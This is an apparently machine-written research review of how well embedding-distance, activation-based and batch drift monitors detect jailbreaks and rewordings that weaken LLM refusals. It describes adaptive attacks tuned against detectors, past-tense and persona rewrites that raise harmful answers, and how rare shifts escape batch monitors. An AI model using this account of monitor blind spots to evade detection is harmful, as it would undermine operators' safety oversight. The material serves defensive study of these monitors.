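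T3's scores also depend on which other prompts are in the test, because the distance to other test prompts determines the size of the neighborhood used for recall and coverage. Removing these two measures raised the error rate from about 1–2% to 20–35% in the researchers' comparison. If a benchmark contains hundreds of similar harmful prompts, each has close neighbors, so its neighborhood is small and may contain no safe prompts. A single request for a film's ending among a thousand questions about parking would have a much wider neighborhood and could look normal. T3 may therefore do worse on live traffic, where harmful requests are rare.

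### Storing examples of harmful prompts

T3 sees no harmful prompts in training, so perhaps it would do better on XSTest if it had some. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HoloAegis*, tested a method that stores labeled examples of both kinds. It uses an existing embedding model without further training, and summarizes the safe and unsafe examples from each benchmark as up to 300 representative points each, called anchors. For a new prompt q and a set of anchors A, it computes

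U(q, A) = −τ log( average of exp((q · a − 1) / τ) )

The average is over the 10 anchors a in the set closest to q, q · a is the cosine similarity between q and a, and τ is 0.05. If all 10 anchors have the same similarity s to q, U is 1 − s. The safety score is U for the unsafe anchors minus U for the safe ones. If a prompt has a similarity of 0.8 to its nearest unsafe anchors and 0.7 to its nearest safe ones, the score is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, which means the prompt is closer to the unsafe anchors.

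Li and colleagues compared this method with two language models trained to classify harmful content. The table gives the AUROC.

| Test set | HoloAegis | ShieldGemma 2B | WildGuard 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 0.962 | 0.862 | 0.963 |
| HarmBench | 0.987 | 0.340 | 0.789 |
| XSTest | 0.625 | 0.798 | 0.982 |

ToxicChat contains both toxic and harmless prompts from real users, so the score of 0.962 is good evidence that distance can sometimes detect harmful content within one source. The HarmBench score is harder to interpret because HarmBench is a collection of harmful requests, so the harmless prompts presumably came from another source. Li and colleagues attribute the high score to the harmful commands lying close together in embedding space.

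On XSTest, the method had labeled examples of the distinction it had to make, but its AUROC was 0.731 with 30 anchors per set and only 0.625 with up to 300. WildGuard scored 0.982, so the text contained the information needed to separate the prompts. Distance in this embedding space did not capture that information, although another embedding model might capture more.

Sending uncertain cases to WildGuard raised the AUROC on XSTest to 0.94, but only because WildGuard judged 96% of the prompts. On HarmBench, a similar arrangement lowered the AUROC from 0.99 to 0.84.

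### Distance inside the model

Detectors can also measure distance in the model's own activations, which reflect how it processes a prompt. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, cite earlier work for the claim that even simple embedding distances can detect crude handcrafted attacks almost perfectly, but they did not test this themselves.

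Their own experiments tested four existing detectors, which use internal signals such as activations or gradients, against adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows the detector and tunes the prompt to evade it. The detectors caught between 0% and 28% of these attacks on Llama 2 7B and none on Vicuna 7B. None of the four measures distance between text embeddings, so the experiments don't directly show how T3 or HoloAegis would do. An embedding-distance detector could well have the same weakness, because an attacker who knows the embedding model can tune a prompt against it too.

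Zhang, Zhao and colleagues propose a method that uses the order of a prompt's neighbors instead of raw distances. At each layer of the model, it ranks 1,600 stored prompts, half harmless and half harmful, by distance from the new prompt and records how high the nearest harmless ones rank. Ordinary prompts should have harmless neighbors at every layer, while jailbreaks tend to move between the two groups. The method caught 76% of adaptive attacks on Llama 2 and 85% on Vicuna.

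Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, measure distance on activations related to refusal. They take the cosine similarity between the refusal direction and the model's activations at three layers and the last five tokens, which gives 15 numbers per prompt. They then compute the Mahalanobis distance from those numbers to a cluster of plain harmless prompts, d₊, and to a cluster of plain harmful ones, d₋. The score is

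M = min(d₊, d₋)

The detector flags prompts whose activations match neither those of ordinary questions nor those of requests the model would refuse. A plain harmful request therefore counts as normal, which makes sense if the model refuses such requests anyway.

The detector was trained without any jailbreaks and had an AUROC of 0.99 on the attack that inspired it, which the researchers had tuned to evade an earlier detector, JBShield. When they tuned further attacks against the new detector with full knowledge of how it worked, only 7% got a harmful answer without being flagged. Derya and Sunar explain that such an attack must weaken the refusal signal while making it look as it does for a harmless prompt, and these two aims conflict.

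The detector was worse at catching natural-sounding attacks. With the threshold set for about 5% false alarms, it caught every prompt in Base64 or Zulu, but only 58% of those from PAIR, an attack in which a language model keeps rewriting a request in fluent language. Derya and Sunar say that PAIR's prompts produce activations close to those of harmless ones. A past-tense question might do the same. This comparison used only 50 prompts per attack, and all the experiments used one model, Llama 3 8B.

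### Tests on rewordings and personas

None of these papers lists past-tense requests among its tests. They do include some related changes, but most of these are easier to notice than an ordinary user's wording.

Persuasion is the closest attack to a change of tone, although it also adds arguments to the request. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested their method on persuasive rewrites, and its AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.94 across four models. On Llama 2, a detector based on the refusal signal scored only 0.43 on the same attack. But the harmful requests came from AdvBench and the harmless prompts from other datasets, so differences between the datasets could have helped here too.

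In HoloAegis, Li and colleagues tested unusual spelling by replacing letters in ToxicChat prompts with lookalike characters. The altered prompts looked stranger to a human reader, but the detector became worse at telling toxic ones from harmless ones, and its AUROC fell from 0.958 to 0.881.

*AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on personas. It uses Mahalanobis distance on the internal features of a small language model to detect ten types of attack, including AIM and DAN, two well-known prompts that tell a model to play a character without restrictions. Across all ten types, the detector caught 95.5% of the attacks, and 96.8% of its alarms were correct.

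This is a strong result for crude attacks, but length may explain part of it. Yang and colleagues trained the detector only on normal prompts of less than 100 characters, to match the short questions that a toll-road company's customers usually ask. AIM and DAN prompts are much longer. The training data also included more than 17,000 jailbreak prompts, so unlike T3, the detector did not learn from normal prompts alone. The test included no harmless requests inside the same personas, so it doesn't show whether the detector would flag a question about parking that began with "You are Max, a cheerful usher".

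Researchers could run a fairer test with JailbreakBench, which pairs its 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless ones on the same topics. They could rewrite both sets in the past tense, or in the same persona or tone, and measure a detector's AUROC for separating the harmful rewrites from the harmless ones. The style, source and topics would then match, so the detector would have to detect the harm itself to score well.

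## Monitors that compare batches of inputs

A detector that scores prompts one at a time is unlikely to flag a past-tense question about a film, because such a question is ordinary. But if a third of the cinema's visitors suddenly switched to the past tense, comparing this week's messages with last month's might reveal the change. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) applies this idea to people who copy a model by collecting its answers. Each of their queries looks plausible alone, so the detector tests whether a whole window of traffic differs from harmless reference traffic.

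### A toxicity filter with seven alarms

Xin and colleagues built DriftGuard around DistilRoBERTa, a small language model that they trained to classify online comments as toxic or non-toxic. DriftGuard compares a new batch of comments with a reference batch in seven ways and signals that the model needs retraining if any difference exceeds its threshold.

Only one of the seven measures the distance between texts. It counts short runs of characters, such as "fil" and "ilm", and converts the counts into frequencies P for the reference batch and Q for the new one. It then computes the Jensen-Shannon distance between them:

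JS(P, Q) = √( ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M) ), where M = (P + Q)/2

One way to measure the distance between two batches is to compare how often each run of characters appears in them. This distance is 0 if the frequencies are identical and largest if the batches have no runs in common. Unlike a distance between embeddings, it depends on spelling, not meaning.

Xin and colleagues tested DriftGuard on two changes in the data. In the first, they trained the classifier on older comments from Civil Comments, a collection from news sites, and applied it to 6,500 comments from 2017. In the second, they trained it on Jigsaw, another set of comments, and applied it to DynaHate, a set of hate speech examples that people wrote to be hard for classifiers. Bold numbers in the table mark the values that triggered an alarm.

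| Monitor | Needs human labels | Alarm level | Civil Comments | DynaHate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text distance | No | 0.30 | 0.0775 | 0.2796 |
| Share of attacks on a group identity | Yes | 0.005 | **+0.0325** | not available |
| Average identity-attack score | Yes | 0.01 | **+0.0313** | not available |
| Classifier's uncertainty | No | 0.03 | +0.0065 | **+0.2188** |
| Average probability of "toxic" | No | 0.03 | −0.0007 | **+0.1409** |
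| Share classified as toxic | No | not stated | −0.0011 | **+0.1653** |
| Toxic comments missed, as a share of all comments | Yes | 0.005 | **+0.0123** | **+0.1311** |

On Civil Comments, the share of all comments that were toxic and missed rose by 1.23 percentage points, but the text distance was only about a quarter of its alarm level. None of the monitors that worked without human labels raised an alarm.

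On DynaHate, the text distance was much larger but still set off no alarm, while the classifier caught only 71% of toxic comments. Judging by the paper's numbers, about 55% of the comments were toxic and the classifier also flagged about 63% of the harmless ones, so the 71% overstates how well it worked. Its accuracy was 55.7%, hardly better than calling every comment toxic. This time, three monitors that used only the classifier's outputs did raise an alarm without labels.

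### Alarm levels and labels

Xin and colleagues set the alarm levels by hand and describe them as choices for the experiment, not universal constants. An alarm level of 0.27 for text distance would have caught DynaHate, so DriftGuard raised no alarm there partly because the level was 0.30. An operator could choose a level more systematically by splitting the reference batch at random many times, measuring the distance between the halves, and setting the alarm above nearly all of those distances. By that standard, even 0.0775 might have been unusual. The paper doesn't report how far apart ordinary batches are, and it has no test in which the comments changed but the classifier worked as well as before, so we don't know how often DriftGuard would raise false alarms.

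The share of all comments that are toxic but missed can also rise without any change in the classifier's ability, because it equals the share of comments that are toxic times the share of those that the classifier misses. On DynaHate it rose from 2.8% to 15.9%. Xin and colleagues had tuned the classifier to catch at least 85% of toxic comments in the reference data where possible. If it had caught exactly 85% in both sets, it would still have missed 8.3% of all comments on DynaHate, because more of them were toxic. On that assumption, the higher share of toxic comments accounts for about 40% of the rise. More toxic comments would also raise the average probability of "toxic", even if the classifier worked perfectly.

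The classifier's performance on Civil Comments may have dropped only slightly. The 2017 batch was about half toxic, and the classifier caught 84.5% of its toxic comments. If the reference batch was also half toxic, the classifier caught about 87% of the toxic comments in that batch.

After an alarm, DriftGuard retrains the classifier on 800 recent comments, mostly ones that it got wrong or nearly got wrong. This raised the share of toxic comments caught to 87.8% on Civil Comments and 85.2% on DynaHate. Xin and colleagues report that retraining on a random but balanced choice of 800 comments did worse, at 85.0% and 81.7%. However, the advantage of choosing difficult comments is uncertain, because the figures for the random choice don't fit the same test data as the other results. On Civil Comments, they fit a test set in which a third of the comments were toxic, while the other results fit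 one in which half were. The DynaHate figures have a similar mismatch.

Labels were essential on Civil Comments, and a live system seldom has them in time. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) suggested a method that needs fewer. They train a second classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones, have people label the inputs it most confidently identifies as new, and check the original model on those. The cinema's staff could likewise read the assistant's answers to the messages that look least like last month's. This helps only if the messages that break the assistant are among the most unusual, and a past-tense question may not be.

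DriftGuard monitors a classifier rather than a model that refuses. A classifier gives each comment one probability, and these are easy to average, but someone has to judge whether each of the cinema assistant's answers reveals the ending. The two experiments also changed which comments arrived, rather than the wording of the same comments. They show that text distance can stay below a plausible-looking alarm level while a safety filter gets worse, but not how text distance responds to a change of tense.

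### How a rare change disappears in an average

An operator could set the alarm level perfectly and still miss a change that affects few messages. Suppose a share e of the cinema's visitors ask for the ending, and these visitors switch from the present tense to the past while all other messages stay the same.

Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, proved that MMD is the distance between two averages. The kernel assigns each text a point in a space with many dimensions, and MMD is the distance between the average point of one batch and that of the other. Let a be the average for the unchanged messages, b the average for the old requests, and b′ the average for the reworded ones. The averages for all traffic are then

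old traffic: (1 − e) a + e b

new traffic: (1 − e) a + e b′

The unchanged messages cancel out when we subtract, which leaves e(b − b′). Therefore

MMD(old traffic, new traffic) = e × MMD(old requests, new requests)

As an example with made-up numbers, suppose one message in a thousand is a request for the ending, so e = 0.001, and the MMD between the old and new requests is 0.3. The MMD for all traffic is then 0.001 × 0.3 = 0.0003.

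The operator can only estimate the averages from a finite number of messages. With a Gaussian kernel, every text lies at distance 1 from the origin, and the estimated difference between two averages of n texts has a random error of roughly 1/√n. Reducing that error to 0.0003 requires about 1/0.0003², or 11 million, messages in each batch.

| Share of traffic that changes | MMD for all traffic | Messages needed, roughly |
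|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.3 | 11 |
| 10% | 0.03 | 1,100 |
| 1% | 0.003 | 110,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.0003 | 11 million |

The last column gives only the order of magnitude, because the exact number depends on the kernel, how varied the messages are and how many errors the operator accepts. But the number always grows with the square of the dilution, so a share one-tenth as large takes a hundred times as many messages.

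Many harmful answers can get through before the monitor has enough data. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 1% of direct requests and 57% of single past-tense rewrites. Ten million messages contain 10,000 requests for the ending. If these were harmful requests answered at GPT-4o's rates, switching them all to the past tense would raise the number of harmful answers from 100 to 5,700, while the average of all the inputs would barely change.

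Even unlimited data would not solve the problem, because the other 99.9% of messages also change over time. Seegmiller and Preum found clear differences between periods in ordinary traffic to OpenAI's models. If new film releases or school holidays shift the cinema's traffic by an MMD of 0.001, that harmless shift is about three times as large as the 0.0003 shift the operator needs to find. A monitor sensitive enough to detect the smaller shift would raise an alarm for both.

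### Measured detection limits

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tests how much of the traffic has to change before a monitor responds. Most of the tests used monitors that track a safety classifier's scores instead of the texts themselves. One of these monitors measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the latest 100 scores and a reference set (the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic). In a simulation based on paraphrased harmful prompts, about 20% of the traffic had to change before this monitor detected the shift in at least 80% of trials.

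Two other methods, CUSUM and EWMA, accumulate small deviations over time. They could detect a change in 4% of the traffic, but only after more than 900 prompts. That share is still 40 times the 0.1% in the cinema example. The simulation was also fairly favorable to the monitors, since the changed prompts were harmful ones mixed into harmless traffic, and every monitor started exactly when the change did.

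When all the inputs changed, MMD on the classifiers' internal embeddings detected the change in all 120 streams, from the first 100 changed prompts. This fits the first row of the table above, where about a dozen messages are enough. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) repeated the image experiments from *Failing Loudly* with 10%, 50% and 100% of the images altered. It found that adversarial changes were the hardest kind to detect when they affected few images.

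Leong also showed that variety among harmless prompts can cause false alarms. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov monitor had a false alarm rate of 4.3% after it was set up on one collection of harmless prompts. The rate rose to 23.4% on a mixture that included creative writing, code and longer conversations. Resetting the alarm level on a representative sample lowered the rate to 2.6%. For CUSUM, one run of this experiment produced false alarms in every stream and another produced hardly any more than before, so its ability to detect 4% may not carry over to real traffic.

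An operator can avoid dilution by comparing only the requests on sensitive topics. If all the messages in the comparison ask for the ending, e is 1 and the change is again easy to find. DriftGuard's two identity monitors were similarly limited to attacks on groups, and both raised an alarm on Civil Comments, but they relied on human annotations to find the attacks. An automatic filter has to recognize the same request in both tenses, and OpenAI's input filters for the o1 models missed far more past-tense requests than direct ones. With such a filter, the operator might see fewer sensitive requests and conclude that traffic had become safer.

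### A reported collapse after one degree of drift

A batch monitor can miss a change that affects only a few inputs, because the unchanged inputs dilute it. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) claims that a safety classifier can fail completely when every embedding moves by a tiny amount. It reports that rotating the embeddings by about one degree reduced a toxicity classifier's AUROC from 0.85 to chance level.

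One experiment used two Qwen language models to convert 10,000 Civil Comments, half of them toxic, into embeddings of length 1. A linear classifier was trained to separate the toxic comments from the others. The embeddings of the test comments were then altered, rescaled to length 1, and classified without retraining.

The main alteration adds random noise to an embedding z:

z′ = (z + ε) / ‖z + ε‖, where each coordinate of ε has standard deviation σ

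The headline result uses σ = 0.02, which the paper defines as the noise in each coordinate. With 896 coordinates, the whole noise vector has a length of about 0.02 × √896 = 0.6. Random noise in so many dimensions is almost perpendicular to the embedding, so it turns the embedding by about arctan(0.6), or 31 degrees. If 0.02 were the length of the whole noise vector, the angle would be about 1.1 degrees.

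| Noise per coordinate | Length of noise | Angle | Reported effect on AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.30 | 17° | falls by less than 5% |
| 0.02 | 0.60 | 31° | near guessing |
| 0.028 | 0.84 | 40° | falls to 0.4975 |

Read this way, the classifier was fairly robust, since it kept most of its accuracy when noise rotated the embeddings by up to 17 degrees. Larger rotations are also easier to detect. A rotation of one degree gives a cosine distance of about 0.00015, which is easy to miss. A rotation of 31 degrees gives a distance of 0.14, roughly a thousand times as large, so a monitor on the same embeddings would have a good chance of detecting it.

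The one-degree figure does fit another alteration in the study, which adds the same vector σv to every embedding, where v has length 1. With σ = 0.02, every embedding z moves by 0.02 in the same direction. A linear classifier's score is w · z + b, so every score changes by the same amount, 0.02 (w · v). The ranking of the comments stays the same, and AUROC depends only on the ranking. Rescaling the embeddings afterward changes the scores slightly, but far too little to make the ranking random. Sahoo and colleagues nevertheless report a collapse for this alteration too, so the experiment's code may not match the published formula.

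Their appendix tries to explain the collapse with a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared score divided by the variance of the noise in it. One passage puts the ratio near 1. A later derivation assumes a typical score of 1 and gets

1 / (896 × 0.02²) ≈ 2.79

Sahoo and colleagues describe this ratio as close to a threshold of 3, below which classification falls to chance. The arithmetic doesn't support that. For classification to fall to chance, the noise would have to change the sign of a score 50% of the time. At a ratio of 2.79, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.6, so it would change the sign of a score of 1 only about 5% of the time. Even at a ratio of 1, it would do so only about 16% of the time.

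A better explanation may be that the embeddings differed little from one another before the noise was added. In a vector of length 1 with 896 coordinates, a typical coordinate is about 0.033. If the embeddings mostly point in similar directions, each coordinate might vary by only 0.01 from comment to comment, and noise of 0.02 would be twice that natural variation. The classifier divides each coordinate by its natural variation, which would make the noise large compared with the differences it had learned. The paper doesn't report how much the coordinates varied, so this is a guess.

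The finding about confidence doesn't depend on the angle. Accuracy fell to 51.7%, but the classifier's average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of its errors had a confidence above 0.8. Random noise can push a score far to the wrong side as easily as to the right one, and a linear classifier assigns high confidence to any extreme score. An operator who watched only average confidence would see a modest decline while the classifier was doing little better than chance. On Civil Comments, DriftGuard's uncertainty monitor also raised no alarm as missed toxic comments increased, although it raised a clear one on DynaHate.

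Sahoo and colleagues also conclude that training a model to follow instructions makes toxic comments harder to separate from harmless ones. But their base model had 0.6 billion parameters and their instruction-tuned model had 4 billion, so the difference in size could explain the result.

### Changed models and unchanged inputs

The noise in this study simulates an update to the language model that produces the embeddings, but the comments don't change. If an operator measured input distance with a separate embedding model, the distance would therefore be exactly zero throughout. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that real updates may change embeddings differently and that the typical size of such changes is unknown.

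Real model updates affect probes to widely varying degrees. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes, which are simple classifiers that use a model's internal activations, and kept them fixed while the model changed. Storing the model's weights with less precision lowered the median AUROC by at most 0.006. Fine-tuning lowered it by 0.037 to 0.057, and the AUROC fell below 0.70 in 13.75% of cases. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) likewise found that fine-tuning a model to refuse harmed fixed probes much more than reducing its precision did. Longer training can do more damage. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes performed barely better than chance within 1,500 further training steps.

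A probe can also stop working as intended while its AUROC hardly changes. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with its next public version or training stage. Across 18 comparisons, AUROC never moved by more than 0.0058, but in the worst case the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%.

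The opposite happened when Mistral 7B Instruct went from version 0.1 to 0.2. The probe flagged far fewer prompts of every kind, and the share of harmful ones it caught dropped from 73.8% to 36.5%, while its AUROC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973. The harmful prompts still scored higher than the harmless ones, but many were now below the old threshold. In the nine comparisons of the study's first phase, Shire and Kim could restore the intended false alarm rate without any new labels by running stored harmless prompts through the new model and resetting the threshold.

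## Why distance and refusal come apart

The table below collects the main cases so far. Few of the experiments measured both an input distance and a change in safety behavior.

| Change | System | Input distance | Effect | Safety behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense, one rewrite | GPT-4o | None reported | Harmful answers: 1% to 57% | Worse |
| Technical terms | GPT-4o | None reported | Compliance: up 19 points | Worse |
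| Misspellings | GPT-4o | None reported | Compliance: up 5 points | Worse |
| Caesar cipher | Eight models | None reported | Compliance: −67 to +16 points | Depends on the model |
| Threatening tone | Average of 16 models | None reported | Unsafe answers: 10.4% to 2.8% | Better |
| Other questions in the same prompt | Three models from 2025 and 2026 | None reported; perplexity fell | Harmful answers: 0% to 52–66% | Worse |
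| Speaker description inside a novel | GPT-4o mini | None reported | Refusals: 96.2% to 29.5% | Worse |
| Safety role | Qwen2.5 7B | None reported | Refusals: 53.2% to 70.9% | Better |
| Activations pushed toward a persona | Llama 3.1 8B | Zero, because the prompts were the same | Refusals: 97.4% to 1.6% | Worse |
| Newer comments | Toxicity filter | 0.08 | Missed toxic comments: up 1.2 points | Worse |
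| Comments written to fool classifiers | Toxicity filter | 0.28 | Missed toxic comments: up 13.1 points | Worse |

Only the last two rows have a measured distance above zero, and both concern a filter that classifies comments. The row with the larger distance also has the larger loss, but a higher share of toxic comments caused part of that loss, and two cases are too few to establish a trend.

For the other rows, we can only judge how large each change looks, which is a poor guide to its effect on refusal. A change of tense weakened GPT-4o's refusals more than jargon or a cipher did. Some changes also made models safer. A distance has no sign, so a monitor would react the same way to a change that strengthens refusal and one that breaks it.

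### What an embedding keeps of a sentence

Embedding models retain information about tense, although their training rewards matching meaning, which might still lead them to discard style. In *What you can cram into a single $&!#\*, vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) trained classifiers to tell from an embedding alone whether a sentence's main verb was in the present or the past. Accuracy ranged from 79.7% to 91.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. The training and test sentences had different main-verb forms, but other verbs in a sentence could still reveal its tense. Accuracy was lowest, at 80% to 87%, for embedding models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, so training on meaning may have slightly reduced the information about tense.

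But a monitor computes distances, and a feature can be easy to read from an embedding and still hardly affect them. Moghadasi (2026), in *Semantically Rich, Metrically Affect-Blind*, compared the two for positive and negative film reviews in eleven embedding models. The effect on distance was measured by

gap = (average cosine similarity of texts with the same label) − (average cosine similarity of texts with different labels)

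Simple classifiers told positive from negative reviews with up to 91.3% accuracy, but the gap was only 0.003 to 0.064. For all-MiniLM-L6-v2, accuracy on one set of reviews was 77.4% and the gap was 0.015.

Moghadasi attributes this to how little of the variation in embeddings concerns sentiment. In four of the models, the direction that separates positive from negative reviews accounted for between 2.4% and 6.7% of the total variance. If a direction accounts for 4% of the variance and reflects only sentiment, the squared distance between a positive and a negative review would be only about 8% larger, on average, than between two positive ones, because the reviews differ in so many other ways.

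Tense could have the same problem, but Moghadasi did not test it. The gap is also an insensitive measure. It was only 0.02 to 0.08 in the three models tested, even for news topics, which embedding models should separate well.

The closest thing to a direct measurement for tense comes from Barančíková and Bojar (2019), in *COSTRA 1.0*. Annotators rewrote 126 Czech sentences in many ways, and the researchers embedded the results with LASER, a model trained on translation. In terms of cosine distance, the averages were:

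| Change to the sentence | Average distance from the original |
|---|---|
| Small edit that greatly changes the meaning | 0.055 |
| Past tense | 0.085 |
| Opposite meaning | 0.098 |
| Formal style | 0.150 |
| Paraphrase | 0.173 |
| More general statement | 0.261 |

Putting a sentence in the past tense changed its embedding about half as much as paraphrasing it did, which fits the idea that monitors overlook tense. The rest of the table fits less well. A formal rewrite was no closer to the original than a sentence with the opposite meaning, so the model doesn't just ignore style and keep meaning. Across the types of change, similarity between embeddings closely followed similarity in spelling, with a correlation of 0.934. The past-tense sentences may be close to the originals only because few letters changed.

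*Unveiling Semantic Information in Sentence Embeddings* (Zhang, Burian and colleagues, 2024) tested SBERT and LaBSE, two models newer than LASER, on a larger version of the same collection. Past-tense rewrites moved the embeddings in a fairly consistent direction, but colloquial rewrites did not. Telltale words such as "in those days" explain part of this consistency, since a method that only counted words also recognized the past tense well. A consistent shift should help a monitor that compares batches, if enough of the traffic changes tense.

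Other studies also find that embeddings depend heavily on wording. According to *Representation biases in sentence transformers* (2023), cosine similarity depends more on whether two sentences mention the same people and things than on whether they share a predicate. *Principles of Concept Representation in Sentence Encoders* (2026) reports that an embedding model without further training separates paraphrases by their wording but mixes up phrases and their negations. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), a long sentence about research grants had a similarity of 0.96 to a version that changed "may be available" to "may very well be available", and 0.98 to a negated version.

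Distances seem to depend on how many words two prompts share, especially nouns. The past-tense question "How did the film end?" still mentions the film and its ending, so it should stay close to "Tell me how the film ends". The more technical "Describe the narrative resolution of the third act" shares almost no words with the original and would probably lie farther away. Yet technical terms did less damage to GPT-4o's refusals than the past tense did.

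### The choice of reference set

Whether a text counts as unusual depends on what a monitor compares it with. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suspect that refusal data contains few past-tense requests, but past-tense questions are common in ordinary traffic.

To see how much this can matter, suppose one number in an embedding is 1 for texts in the past tense and 0 for all others. If a share p of the reference set is in the past tense, this number has a mean of p and a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). A past-tense text then lies above the mean by

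(1 − p) / √(p(1 − p)) = √((1 − p) / p) standard deviations

Suppose 1% of the prompts in the refusal data and 30% of those in daily traffic are in the past tense. Measured on tense alone, a past-tense question is then about 10 standard deviations from the average of the refusal data but only 1.5 from the average of the traffic.

Mahalanobis distance combines such deviations over every direction. If an embedding has 384 numbers that vary independently in a bell curve, the squared distance of a typical text is about 384, with a standard deviation of about 28. The past tense adds about 99 to this total when distance is measured against the refusal data, which is enough to stand out, but only about 2 when it is measured against the traffic, which is too little to distinguish from ordinary variation.

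An operator can't solve this just by using the refusal data as the reference set. Operators who rent a model from another company usually don't have that data, and a harmless question about parking would also be far from a collection of harmful requests.

### Moves along and across the refusal direction

The direction in which a request moves may matter more than how far it moves. Researchers usually find the refusal direction by running many harmful and harmless prompts through a model and recording its activations at the last token:

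v = (average activations for harmful prompts) − (average activations for harmless prompts)

Adding v to the activations can make a model refuse harmless requests, and removing it can stop the model from refusing harmful ones.

Suppose the activations consist of only two numbers, v points along the first, and the model refuses whenever the first number is above zero. The positions below are made up.

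| Request | Activations | Distance moved | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tell me how the film ends" | (1, 2) | 0 | Refusal |
| "How did the film end?" | (−0.5, 2) | 1.5 | Answer |
| "Describe the narrative resolution of the third act" | (1, 8) | 6 | Refusal |

The technical wording moves the prompt four times as far as the past tense does, but across the refusal direction rather than along it, and the model still refuses. Real models follow this pattern less closely. Zhong and Li's persona direction removed most of Llama's refusals, although it overlapped only slightly with the refusal direction.

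Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, checked whether similarity and direction predict when a string of characters tuned to break refusal on one request will also work on others. They tested 990,000 combinations on each of four models, all small or old.

A string's success on a request was only weakly related to how closely that request resembled, in meaning, the one the string was tuned for. Similarity explained at most 0.6% of the variation in success when measured with a separate embedding model, and up to 4.8% when measured on the model's own activations. A statistical model based on the refusal direction explained 19% to 69%. It used how strongly the request activated the refusal direction, how far the string pushed the activations back along that direction, and how far the string moved them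 sideways.

On Qwen2.5 3B, a push that was one standard deviation stronger multiplied the odds of success by about 21, but a sideways shift that was larger by one standard deviation multiplied them by only about 1.3. The same increase in sideways shift cut the odds by more than half on Vicuna and by about a quarter on Llama 2.

This is good evidence that direction matters, but weaker evidence about the size of an edit, because Ball and colleagues compared two different requests, not a request and its rewording. When they tested ten paraphrases of each request, the refusal direction predicted much less. The correlation between a paraphrase's change along that direction and the change in the attack's success was −0.18 on Llama 3.2 1B and −0.08 on Qwen. Both correlations have the expected sign, but the effect of ordinary paraphrasing was small.

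### Sharp boundaries and the Wasserstein bound

A response is usually either a refusal or not, so a small change in a request's position along the refusal direction may matter a great deal near the boundary and hardly at all elsewhere. Suppose the probability of refusal is 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is that position. Moving from s = 6 to s = 4 lowers the probability from 99.8% to 98.2%. Moving the same distance from s = 1 to s = −1 lowers it from 73% to 27%.

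*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) found that rewording an answer can sharply change the score it gets from Llama Guard 3, a model that scores the safety of conversations. The researchers reworded a standard refusal in several ways, including as a pirate might say it, and scored each version as the answer to a range of prompts. Every version's average safety score was between 0.95 and 1, but each rewording's score differed from the original's by 0.87 or more on at least one prompt. Because the test reworded answers, it shows that safety judgments can change abruptly but doesn't measure refusal itself.

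If there were a limit on how abruptly refusal could change, a small input distance would guarantee a small change in the refusal rate. Let f(x) be the probability that a model refuses a prompt with embedding x, and suppose that for any two prompts

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L ‖x − y‖

L is the most that the refusal probability can change per unit of distance. To compare two batches of equal size, pair each old input with a new one and average the distances within the pairs. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average that any pairing can achieve:

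W(P, Q) = minimum over all pairings of E‖x − y‖

Here x comes from the old inputs P and y from the new inputs Q. In the best pairing, the refusal probability changes by at most L times the distance within each pair. Averaging over the pairs gives

|refusal rate on P − refusal rate on Q| ≤ L × W(P, Q)

For example, suppose two old inputs lie at 0 and 1 on a line, and two new ones at 0.1 and 1.3. The best pairing matches 0 with 0.1 and 1 with 1.3, so W is (0.1 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.2. If L is 0.5, the refusal rate can change by at most 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, or 10 percentage points.

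Nobody knows L. Testing pairs of prompts gives only a lower limit on L, because refusal may change more abruptly between two untested prompts.

A rough calculation suggests that L could be too large for the bound to help. Suppose the past tense moves English requests as far as it moved the Czech sentences, a cosine distance of 0.085. For embeddings of length 1, a cosine distance d corresponds to a straight-line distance of √(2d), or about 0.41 here. The same bound applies to the rate of harmful answers, which rose by 56 percentage points on GPT-4o, so L would be at least 0.56 / 0.41, or about 1.4. With that L, the bound would allow the rate to change by about 80 percentage points over the straight-line distance of the Czech paraphrases, which was about 0.59.

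The bound fails completely when the embedding model gives the same embedding to prompts that the language model treats differently. This happens when Max's description is so long that the embedding model cuts off the input before the visitor's message, so "Tell me how the film ends" and "How did the film end?" have the same embedding. If the assistant always refuses the first and always answers the second, no L can satisfy 1 ≤ L × 0. If all the visitors switched to the past tense, the refusal rate could fall from 100% to zero with W = 0. A distance of 0.01 between the two prompts is almost as bad, because L would have to be at least 100.

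It is harder to measure how often real models treat neighboring prompts differently. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) collected about 10,000 harmless prompts, including five rewordings of each original. They scored each wrong refusal by comparing the refused prompt with the most similar prompts the model had accepted. Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B both refused about 4.7% of the prompts, but the researchers classed 40.9% of Mistral's refusals as severely inconsistent, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's.

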